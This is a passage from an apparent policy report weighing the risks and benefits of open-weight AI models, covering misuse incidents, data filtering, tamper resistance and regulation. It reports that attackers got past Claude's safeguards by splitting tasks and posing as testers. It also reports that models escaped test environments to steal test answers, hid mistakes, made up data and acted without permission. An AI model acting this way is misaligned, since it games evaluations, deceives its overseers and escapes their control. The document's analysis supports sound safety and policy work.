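This advance notice helps only people who can use the better model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, so at first only selected partners could use it to prepare. The notice is also less useful if criminals can get past a closed model's safeguards during those months.

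### Harm that has already happened

The clearest harm from open models so far is sexual imagery of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-made images in a month. The charity examined about half of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Users made the images mainly with openly available generators.

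Closed services have produced abusive images as well. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised pictures. The company restricted the feature after regulators intervened. Keeping the model closed had not prevented the abuse, but it let the company change the service for everyone at once, which nobody could do for image generators that people had already downloaded.

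The best-documented cases of hacking with AI involve closed models. Wallace and colleagues mention reports that criminals and other attackers had used language models to write fraudulent messages and attack software. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company closed the accounts and warned the victims.

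This case supports both sides of the debate over open models. A closed model with trained refusals helped a serious attacker, so the attacker did not need open weights. But Anthropic discovered the operation because it could see how customers used its model. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, probably nobody would have known that AI was involved.

States have used open models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, which Meta's terms prohibited. This became known because the researchers had published papers about it. Most criminals do not publish such papers, so a count of known incidents reflects which companies monitor their customers more than which models attackers prefer.

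Two incidents in the summer of 2026 had no human attacker. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's closed models tried to break into Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face fended them off with some effort and the help of open-weight models. Constantin reports that in August the open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a test's answers online. Both incidents are warnings about controlling models more than examples of misuse, and neither happened because someone had published a model's weights.

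### What nobody has measured

No large published trial has compared attackers using an open-weight model with attackers using an equally capable closed model whose safeguards are on. Developers need this comparison to decide whether to publish a model's weights. The small Beam study does not provide it, because the two models it compared did not differ in access in this way. The big laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a trial of similar size with the much stronger models of late 2026.

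Most uplift trials also study beginners. A trained biologist with bad intentions might gain less from a model because they have less to learn, or more because they can spot its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the effect may depend on what users already know. It also reports that AI systems have done better than the typical expert at some digital tasks, including getting DNA orders past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous ones. These tasks are separate stages of a longer process. No test has followed that process from an idea to a working weapon, and none should, because it would be too dangerous.

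The simulated networks used in hacking tests are becoming more realistic, but they cannot show how often criminals with an open-weight model would succeed against real companies, or how many more people would try. Neither government has published a worst-case test like OpenAI's for the strongest Chinese models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, and AISI did not retrain the models it studied, so somebody with money and skill might draw considerably more capability from the same weights than these tests found.

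Better tests would narrow some of these gaps, but a good result would still not prove that a model is safe. According to Zhang, David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking four months later, but no government has published a test showing how close the two are in biology.

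## Whether safeguards can survive release

If safeguards survived the release of a model's weights, developers could publish very capable models with much less danger, and the case for restriction would be weaker. But a skilled person who has the weights of one of today's models can remove its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had modified to resist tampering. Each of the 21 failed against at least one kind of tampering that lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth.

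A refusal blocks an ability that the model still has, so some researchers have tried to stop models from acquiring dangerous abilities.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A developer can remove documents on dangerous subjects from the training data before this stage begins. Researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), training language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

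Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list based on biology papers. More than 90 percent of the documents passed this check. A small language model then checked whether the rest concerned dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, about 8 percent of the documents.

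The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 percent just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions whose answers other models could guess from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test, in which a model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general abilities were as good as those of an unfiltered model.

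The researchers then tried to put the missing biology back by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as the best protections added after pretraining lasted. Those protections also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

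The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave the filtered models a summary of the relevant paper along with each question, the models answered well. Someone could do much the same by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a person could search for the papers without the model, so the model would add little. This seems too optimistic about beginners, since finding a paper is easier than understanding it. In the trial of novices on difficult biology problems, those who had AI did far better than those with only the internet. But a model with no knowledge of a field may search its literature badly, as human beginners do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

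A second defence, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It did stop the models from using the papers they were given. But no defence in the study worked when the researchers both supplied the papers and fine-tuned the models.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Obtaining that text may cost more than the computing. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and really dangerous material would probably be harder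 to assemble.

Several studies from 2026 support the finding that filtering outlasts protections added later. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which keeps the harmless parts of a page that contains a few risky sentences. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models.

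Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which lower the model's loss, the researchers took one step that raised the loss on medical text and so made the model worse at predicting it. In simplified form, the extra step is

θ ← θ + cη∇L_F(θ)

where L_F is the loss on medical text, c sets the strength of the suppression, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary training. With about a billion weights, a model that had only undergone filtering needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. With suppression as well, it needed 2.09 million. That is a twentyfold improvement, but two million tokens is only about a hundredth of one percent of the text used to train the model.

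These numbers are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, while *Deep Ignorance* tested models on factual questions. A model can probably pick up the style of medical writing long before it learns many facts. The models also differed in size and training, so neither study reliably shows how long a filter would last in a leading model.

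The most discouraging results come from Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute. They studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of these specialised tools, and the makers of two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already leave out data on many viruses. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights without any viral proteins. As intended, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. This took at most $79 of computing for the largest model, and most of the sequences are public and free.

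Undoing the filter cost more for larger models. The biggest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights as the ones in this study, so the cost could become an obstacle. But a cost of $80 would have to rise more than ten-thousandfold to exceed the budget of an attacker with $1 million. Filtering is therefore more likely to stop an amateur than a well-funded team, unless the team cannot get the data needed to undo it.

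Maiwald and colleagues found one reason to think that controlling data could work. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models stayed poor at those families, and training on the others did not make up for it. If governments or laboratories kept the most dangerous biological data private, an attacker might have nothing suitable to fine-tune a model on.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

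O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as facts about a particular virus. It seems to work badly for general tendencies such as toxic language.

Hacking falls between the two groups. It involves some specialised facts, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing the program. A developer who removed everything useful to hackers would also remove much of what programmers want from the model. Casper and colleagues, who list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence.

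Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best practical example so far. Removing hacking material from its training data lowered its score on the company's hacking test by far less than the rest of its new training raised it. A stricter filter might have lowered it further, but the result suggests that most of the improvement came from general skill.

The missing material is also easier to find in cybersecurity than in biology. Security researchers routinely publish the flaws they discover so that companies can fix them, and keeping this information private would hurt defenders. Some defenders also run open-weight models on their own computers to look for flaws, as Tse and colleagues point out. Weakening those models would make their work harder.

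Casper and colleagues report that filtering also failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that OpenAI found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much they removed or how, so outsiders can't easily tell whether filtering failed because the idea was flawed or because the developer carried it out poorly.

### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers start with a model that has learned dangerous material and try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Some train the model against simulated tampering so that its safeguards survive later attempts to change it. Others use "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget a subject.

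Researchers often report that their tamper-resistant safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. The designers tend to train against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. Methods that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model, has tended to hide it instead.

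O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had a language model rewrite scientific papers to include errors and mixed the results into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still helped the models guess by making them more familiar with the subject.

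A newer idea, explored in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), is to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model from the start and remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues explain that a developer could get two models this way, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A vaccine laboratory could then use abilities that the public version lacked. So far researchers have shown this only in small models.

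All these methods work best when the dangerous subject is easy to separate from useful ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medical knowledge raised the loss on medical questions about seven times as much as on biology questions, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. A developer might accept some damage to biology in return for safety, but the subject nearest to hacking is programming, which many customers care about most.

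A developer can also share a model without handing over all of it, by keeping some layers on its own server, tying the model to particular hardware, or encrypting it. These arrangements preserve some control, but the model is not really open-weight because users cannot run the whole thing independently. Splitting a model slows it down, and existing encryption methods can handle only tens of millions of weights.

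### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can still test what the model could do without them. It can modify a copy as an attacker would, test its dangerous abilities, and compare the results with those of models already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This testing matters more for larger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more as models grow.

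Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a way to find an upper bound on what others could get out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like their own give only a lower bound, because someone may find a better attack. O'Brien's view is more convincing, since a developer's testers have a few weeks or months and attackers can keep trying for years.

The test protects people only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may have to start again to repair it. The developer has already paid for the training by then, so it has a strong financial reason to publish anyway. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. They observed in July 2025 that Meta had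 just published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Worst-case testing measures the danger more directly in hacking than in biology, where testers have to use written questions and harmless substitutes. Hacking is also where developers are least able to remove the danger.

### Tracing models after release

Researchers can try to track a model after its release. A developer can hide a pattern in the weights, called a watermark, that identifies later copies. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to work out whether one was built from the other. This could help a website find altered versions of a model it has banned, or help a developer enforce its licence.

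Ordinary changes can make some watermarks undetectable, even when nobody is trying to remove them. Checking whether two models are related takes little compute, but mapping the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work poorly on models that combine several parent models or were trained to imitate another model's answers.

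Tracing is most useful when people share altered models openly. It would do little against someone who downloads a model and uses it at home to plan a biological attack, because there would be no public copy to find. In a cyberattack, investigators may see only the attacker's commands and be unable to tell which model wrote them. Tse and colleagues still think tracing is worthwhile because it makes anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators afterwards.

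A related technique might let developers prove how they trained a model, for example that they left out certain data. The public mostly has to trust what companies say about this. Cryptographers can produce such proofs for small models, but proofs for the largest models still require too much computing to be practical.

Few developers have reported using any of these defences. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and only gpt-oss came with a worst-case tampering test. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing, though some developers may have used them without saying so. Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to develop such safeguards, which cost money and offer only partial protection. A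 few developers have done more since then, including Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.AI with GLM-5.3.

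## The argument for keeping models open

Developers cannot yet make safeguards that reliably survive release, so supporters of open models defend publishing weights on other grounds. They argue that openness makes AI safer, keeps a few firms from gaining too much power, and spreads economic and scientific benefits. They also argue that closed models are dangerous. People who want some restriction often agree with much of this. Tse and colleagues want developers to suspend the release of the most dangerous models, but they list outside scrutiny, research, innovation and a wider spread of power among the benefits of open weights.

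### Outside scrutiny and safety research

The safety argument has three premises: outsiders find dangers that a developer misses, they need the weights for some of this work, and their discoveries protect more people than they endanger.

The need for weights is the easiest to establish. Researchers can question a model and study its answers through an API, but most interpretability research needs the weights because it tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining and altering the calculations inside it. Having only API access can hinder even research on fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues describe a team that left two families of OpenAI models out of a comparison because it could not tell whether they differed only in their fine-tuning.

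Some important research on AI risk has depended on open weights. EleutherAI built Pythia to help researchers understand how language models work, as Chatham House notes. *TamperBench* could tamper with 21 models because their weights were available. Researchers also needed weights to find the strings of characters that defeat refusals in both open and closed models. They used the weights to calculate how changing the text of a request would affect a model's output, and kept the changes that made a harmful answer more likely. Their discovery exposed a fault in closed models but also gave attackers a new method, and whether it does more good than harm depends on who acts on it first.

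Defenders can also use open models directly. A company that cannot send its private code to an outside provider can run an open-weight model on its own computers to sort reports of possible flaws, draft repairs and write tests. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) considers this the most credible near-term role for such models. It also warns that the company must pay for computers and engineers instead of an API. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more in staff time than it saves.

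One objection to keeping models open is that attackers get the same models. The best closed models are also better at hacking than open ones, so defenders who can use them have an advantage. But this helps only the defenders to whom companies give access, as with Claude Mythos Preview. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues that such unequal access is making software harder to secure. Open weights are therefore most useful to defenders who can't get that access.

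### Whether many eyes find flaws in weights

Supporters often borrow a saying from open-source software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If n people examine a program independently, and each has a chance p of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw, a hundred reviewers together have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and three hundred have a 95 percent chance. But if each reviewer's chance is one in ten thousand, three hundred reviewers together have only a 3 percent chance.

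Programmers can read code, and a bug is often in just a few lines. Nobody can find a flaw by reading a trillion numbers, so for someone who only looks at the weights, p is close to zero. People find flaws in models by trying unusual requests, fine-tuning the model or connecting it to other software. Having many people do this helps, and Seger and colleagues think open weights are more useful for such complicated problems than for simple bugs, which a developer can find by paying the public to report them.

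Shared tests and model size both reduce the number of useful reviewers. Reviewers who all run the same public tests will miss the same flaws, and few outsiders can run the largest models at all. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

The saying is even less true of repairs. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux, the open-source operating system, can send the fix to the project, which can add it for everyone. But changing a model's weights to correct one behaviour may alter others, and old copies stay in use. Adriano Koshiyama gives the example of biased face recognition software that nobody fixed, and the same could happen with models.

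### Concentrated power

If a few companies own every strong model, they can raise prices, change their terms, or decide what people may use AI for. Chatham House complains that a list of AI risks by DeepMind researchers mentions this risk only indirectly. Open weights limit that power because anyone with a copy can keep using the model whatever the developer does, and other companies can host it. Taboga reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for a time after Kimi K3's launch because it lacked computing capacity. If the model had stayed closed, those customers would have had to wait for Moonshot or choose something else, but once the weights were public they could go to another host.

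Open models have also reduced the leading American companies' share of at least one market. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. Some of the remaining traffic went to other companies' closed models, and OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most people. The four companies' traffic still grew nearly fortyfold, but total traffic grew much faster.

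However, openness can also lead to concentration. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that 69 percent of new fine-tuned and adapted models in February 2026 were based on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A flaw in Qwen could spread to all of these models. Seger and colleagues add that the original developer benefits from outsiders' improvements and can hire people who already know its models.

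But leadership among open models has not lasted long so far. Meta's share of these new models peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent by February 2026, while Qwen's was only 1 percent in January 2024. A business that depends on Qwen can also keep its copy while it switches to another model, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

A more serious objection is that publishing weights spreads the ability to use and adapt a model but not the ability to train the next one. Taboga argues that open models shift profits between companies but do not eliminate those profits. The large American companies still have their customers, data centres and the products built around their models. A bank that wants guaranteed service and a supplier it can hold liable gets neither by downloading a model. Seger and colleagues think openness does least to spread influence over how society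 governs AI. For example, a single company usually decides whether to publish a model's weights.

The argument is strong on dependence, because no supplier can take the weights away from a user who has a copy. It is weaker on political power, because nobody can say how likely it is that a few AI companies will gain lasting control over society. The likelihood of catastrophic misuse of open weights is also unknown, so someone who dismisses one of these dangers as speculative should be equally sceptical of the other.

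### Economic and scientific benefits

The economic argument is that people can run a published model while paying only for computing, adapt it to needs its developer ignored, and build on it without paying to train their own. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 open language models, counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated software tests may fetch the same model many times, while a company that serves a model to a million customers may download it only once. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. These are small by 2026 standards, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would not affect most downloads. It would affect more of the work people do with open models, because much of the heavy use is of large models.

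*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the savings from open models, using data from OpenRouter. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the traffic in the data, although they cost about six times as much as open ones on average. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests. They estimate that switching in all those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

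The $24.8 billion is a saving people could have made but didn't. Nagle and Yue also estimated that existing users of open models would lose between $350 million and $1.23 billion by moving to closed ones, which is closer to the benefit people actually received. Both estimates extrapolate from a service with just under 1 percent of the market. Customers may also have had good reasons to pay more, such as trust in the supplier or the cost of switching, in which case part of the larger saving was never available. But the estimates leave out models that people run on their own machines and the gains from fine-tuning.

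More people have switched since. *State of AI* (2026) found that open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But the strongest open models are no longer far cheaper than their rivals. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 cost less than a twentieth as much per word as OpenAI's comparable model. In July 2026, running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker open model GLM-5.2 cost $712.

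Low cost is also useful in science and medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Three were unbeaten by any model that cost the same or less, and two of those three were open-weight. The open models were less decisive than the boldest closed ones, but also less prone to serious failures. A hospital could run an open model itself, without sending patients' records to another company.

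Chatham House stresses the benefits for languages that large companies neglect. BLOOM works in 46 languages, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, uses open-source technology to build AI that preserves the Māori language. These benefits are real, but their economic value is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and relied on comparisons with older kinds of openness. One study they cite projects that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national incomes in the long run. Ordinary software is a poor guide to open-weight models, because few programs cost as much to make or could do as much harm.

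### Failures at closed developers

People who favour closed models assume that the developer can keep the weights secure, see how people use the model, and step in when something goes wrong. Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt each assumption, some stronger than others.

The attack on Hugging Face in July began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off. According to Willison, the model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the model was its own.

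OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaviour in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says that models had tried to hide mistakes, made up data and acted without permission during training or testing. OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. In October it disclosed four further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

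The intrusion at Anthropic was different because outsiders carried it out. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents got in through third-party software. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a group of security researchers. They reached some of the company's sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and internal messages, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic said they did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day.

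This intrusion is only weak evidence that somebody could steal a closed model, because a careful company protects its weights better than its meeting notes, and Anthropic's weights apparently stayed safe. But the intrusion does show that a leading AI developer can have a serious gap in its security, and the weights of a strong closed model are worth far more to a thief than a list of salaries. Even after a successful theft, only one group would have the model at first, whereas publication makes it available to everyone.

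The incidents at OpenAI are better evidence against relying on closed developers. An off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose some of the worst cases. The public also had to rely on the company to report what its models had done.

The incidents show that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. Defenders of closed models can reply that the incidents are not evidence that publishing the same models would reduce the danger. OpenAI could at least investigate, stop its tests and change its procedures. If someone had downloaded an equally capable model and run it carelessly at home, there might have been no report. That reply is sound, and it is a reason to supervise companies like OpenAI more closely, whatever a government decides about open weights.

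### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Since 2023, critics have accused closed developers of exaggerating the risks so that governments will shut out their competitors. Chatham House reports this accusation but cites no records of lobbying to support it. Good evidence would include internal documents in which executives dismissed their own public warnings, or private requests to drop duties they had welcomed in public. Requests for rules that were cheap for the companies but expensive for small rivals would also count against them, especially if the rules covered models that posed no serious danger.

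The known evidence suggests commercial motives, but it does not show that anyone disbelieved the warnings about safety. Google and Microsoft asked for guardrails that suited their business, employees of AI companies helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy.

Other evidence counts against the charge. Restrictions would hurt Stability AI and Z.AI, which publish their models' weights, but both have accepted that some models need testing before release. Government testers in Britain and America have independently found that open-weight models can carry out serious attacks on practice networks. Britain has also not introduced the rules against open models that the large companies may have wanted.

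A rule can also protect large companies even when everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a compulsory test costs £2 million. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that makes £10 billion a year, and 20 percent for one that makes £10 million. A government can avoid much of this disparity by exempting weaker models or paying for the tests itself. Companies' responses to these proposals would be a useful sign of what they want.

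Developers of open models also have commercial motives. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers publish models mainly for longer-term gains.

If a company has a motive to call open models dangerous, that is a good reason to discount its word. If it would call them dangerous whether or not they were, its warning is not evidence either way. But an argument whose premises other people can check does not depend on the honesty of whoever makes it, and neither do the results of a government's hacking tests.

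### What could replace open weights

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that opening different parts of an AI system affects innovation, security and accountability differently. The useful question is therefore which benefits require open weights. The table draws mainly on the substitutes that Seger and colleagues proposed.

| Benefit | Possible substitute | What people would still lose |
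|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs and harmful answers | Rewards for public reports; outside testers | Little, if the developer listens |
| Testing a model after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Freedom to choose any data and method |
| Interpretability research | Deeper access for researchers, or downloads for vetted groups | Independence from the developer's permission |
| Repeating an experiment years later | A promise to keep old models available | Certainty that the developer will keep it |
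| Building new applications | Plug-ins and fine-tuning services | Control over price and terms |
| Using confidential data or working offline | Licensed copies on the customer's machines | Access for people who cannot get a licence |
| Price competition between hosts | Licences for several hosts | The right of any company to compete |
| Sharing the profits | Taxes, or a company's pledge to give away extreme profits | Little, if governments and companies follow through |
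| A public say in how society uses AI | Citizens' assemblies and regulation | Little, since open weights add little to this |

Some of these substitutes have been tried. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in API credits for reports of faults in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions. They contained few problems that its own testers had missed, but the company learned from them which attacks were most common. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, mostly by asking it questions, a kind of work that does not require publishing the weights.

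Researchers' access to a model's internals is harder to replace, because the developer of a closed model still decides what they may study. Seger and colleagues call this "independence by permissions". They suggested that a body representing several interests should allocate access, and that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce might do this. Its successor, the AI Security Institute, now tests leading models itself. Giving other researchers access would be a larger step, and companies would have to accept that some researchers would publish embarrassing results.

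When researchers need their own copy of the model, a developer could check and record who they are and watermark each copy, which might identify the source of a leak. But as more researchers receive copies, the arrangement becomes closer to open release, with much the same risk and fewer of the benefits.

The remaining users need independence from the developer. A ministry needs the weights if it wants an AI system that no foreign company can withdraw, and so does a researcher who wants to criticise a developer without asking its permission. Many of these users could manage with a model some way behind the frontier, but a small company defending itself against the latest hacking models may not be able to.

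## What restrictions are possible and whether they would work

A restriction on open models is justified only if it reduces the risk and its drawbacks are acceptable. Even if a model is dangerous, a rule may burden careful developers at home and have no effect on a careless one abroad. Governments and companies have nine main options.

| Measure | Who must obey | Means of enforcement | What it misses |
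|---|---|---|---|
| Ban: the law forbids publishing weights, or using certain published models | Developers or users | Fines and prosecution | Publishers abroad; private copies |
| Licence: a developer needs a regulator's permission to publish | Developers within the regulator's reach | Refusal; penalties for publishing anyway | Publishers abroad; models that turn out to be dangerous after approval |
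| Mandatory tests: a model above a set size or ability must undergo safety tests before release | Developers above the threshold | Inspection of results; fines | Models below the threshold; dangers that testers did not look for |
| Delayed or tiered release: access depends on the model's danger and widens in steps | Developers, and hosts during the early steps | Company policy, or a condition of a licence | Everything that happens after the last step |
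| Liability: whoever carelessly enables a harm pays for it | Developers, modifiers or hosts | Lawsuits | Defendants abroad or without money; harms too large to pay for |
| Export controls: sending models, chips or know-how abroad requires a licence | Exporters | Criminal and civil penalties | Misuse at home; anything already public |
| Hosting limits: platforms must remove certain models or check their customers | Download sites and cloud companies | Inspection and fines | Direct sharing; hosts abroad |
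| Purchasing limits: public bodies and their contractors may not use certain models | Agencies and contractors | Contract terms | Everyone else, including criminals |
| Voluntary restraint: a developer decides not to publish | Only that developer | Reputation | Competitors |

These measures overlap, since a regulator that grants licences, for example, needs test results. Most apply to the developer before it publishes a model. After that, a government can only pursue users, hosts and people with the money to pay damages.

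Liability is the least settled option. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model to do harm. A court could blame the developer, the person who removed the safeguards or the website that hosted the altered version. Until courts decide, the threat of a lawsuit gives developers only a vague reason to be careful.

In the United States, a ban or licensing requirement might also be unconstitutional. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech protections either way. American courts have protected source code as speech, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights for ideas, so the argument for protecting weights is probably weaker.

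### American rules on reporting and testing

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found, but it did not stop anyone from publishing a model. Ten thousand processors, each doing a million billion useful calculations a second, would need almost four months to reach that threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

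Biden's order also led to the NTIA report of July 2024, which advised the government to monitor open models instead of restricting them. The agency proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with warning signs, and restrict access if the evidence justified it. This plan suits a danger that grows slowly, and it needs a steady supply of information. President Trump ended one source of that information when he revoked the order in January 2025.

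California's legislature passed a stronger rule, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and be able to shut the models down. Nobody can shut down a published model, so the bill's sponsor limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Open developers still feared lawsuits over versions that other people had altered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

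A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which was previously voluntary. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law treats open and closed models alike, and a company may publish risky weights if its own framework allows it.

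### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that developers of closed models must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it restricts use or requires large customers to negotiate separately. Kimi K3's licence requires separate agreements for bigger firms, so it would probably not qualify.

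An open model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. According to Tse and colleagues, these include evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from intruders. Anyone who modifies a published model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes greatly alter its abilities or risk.

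The Commission presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

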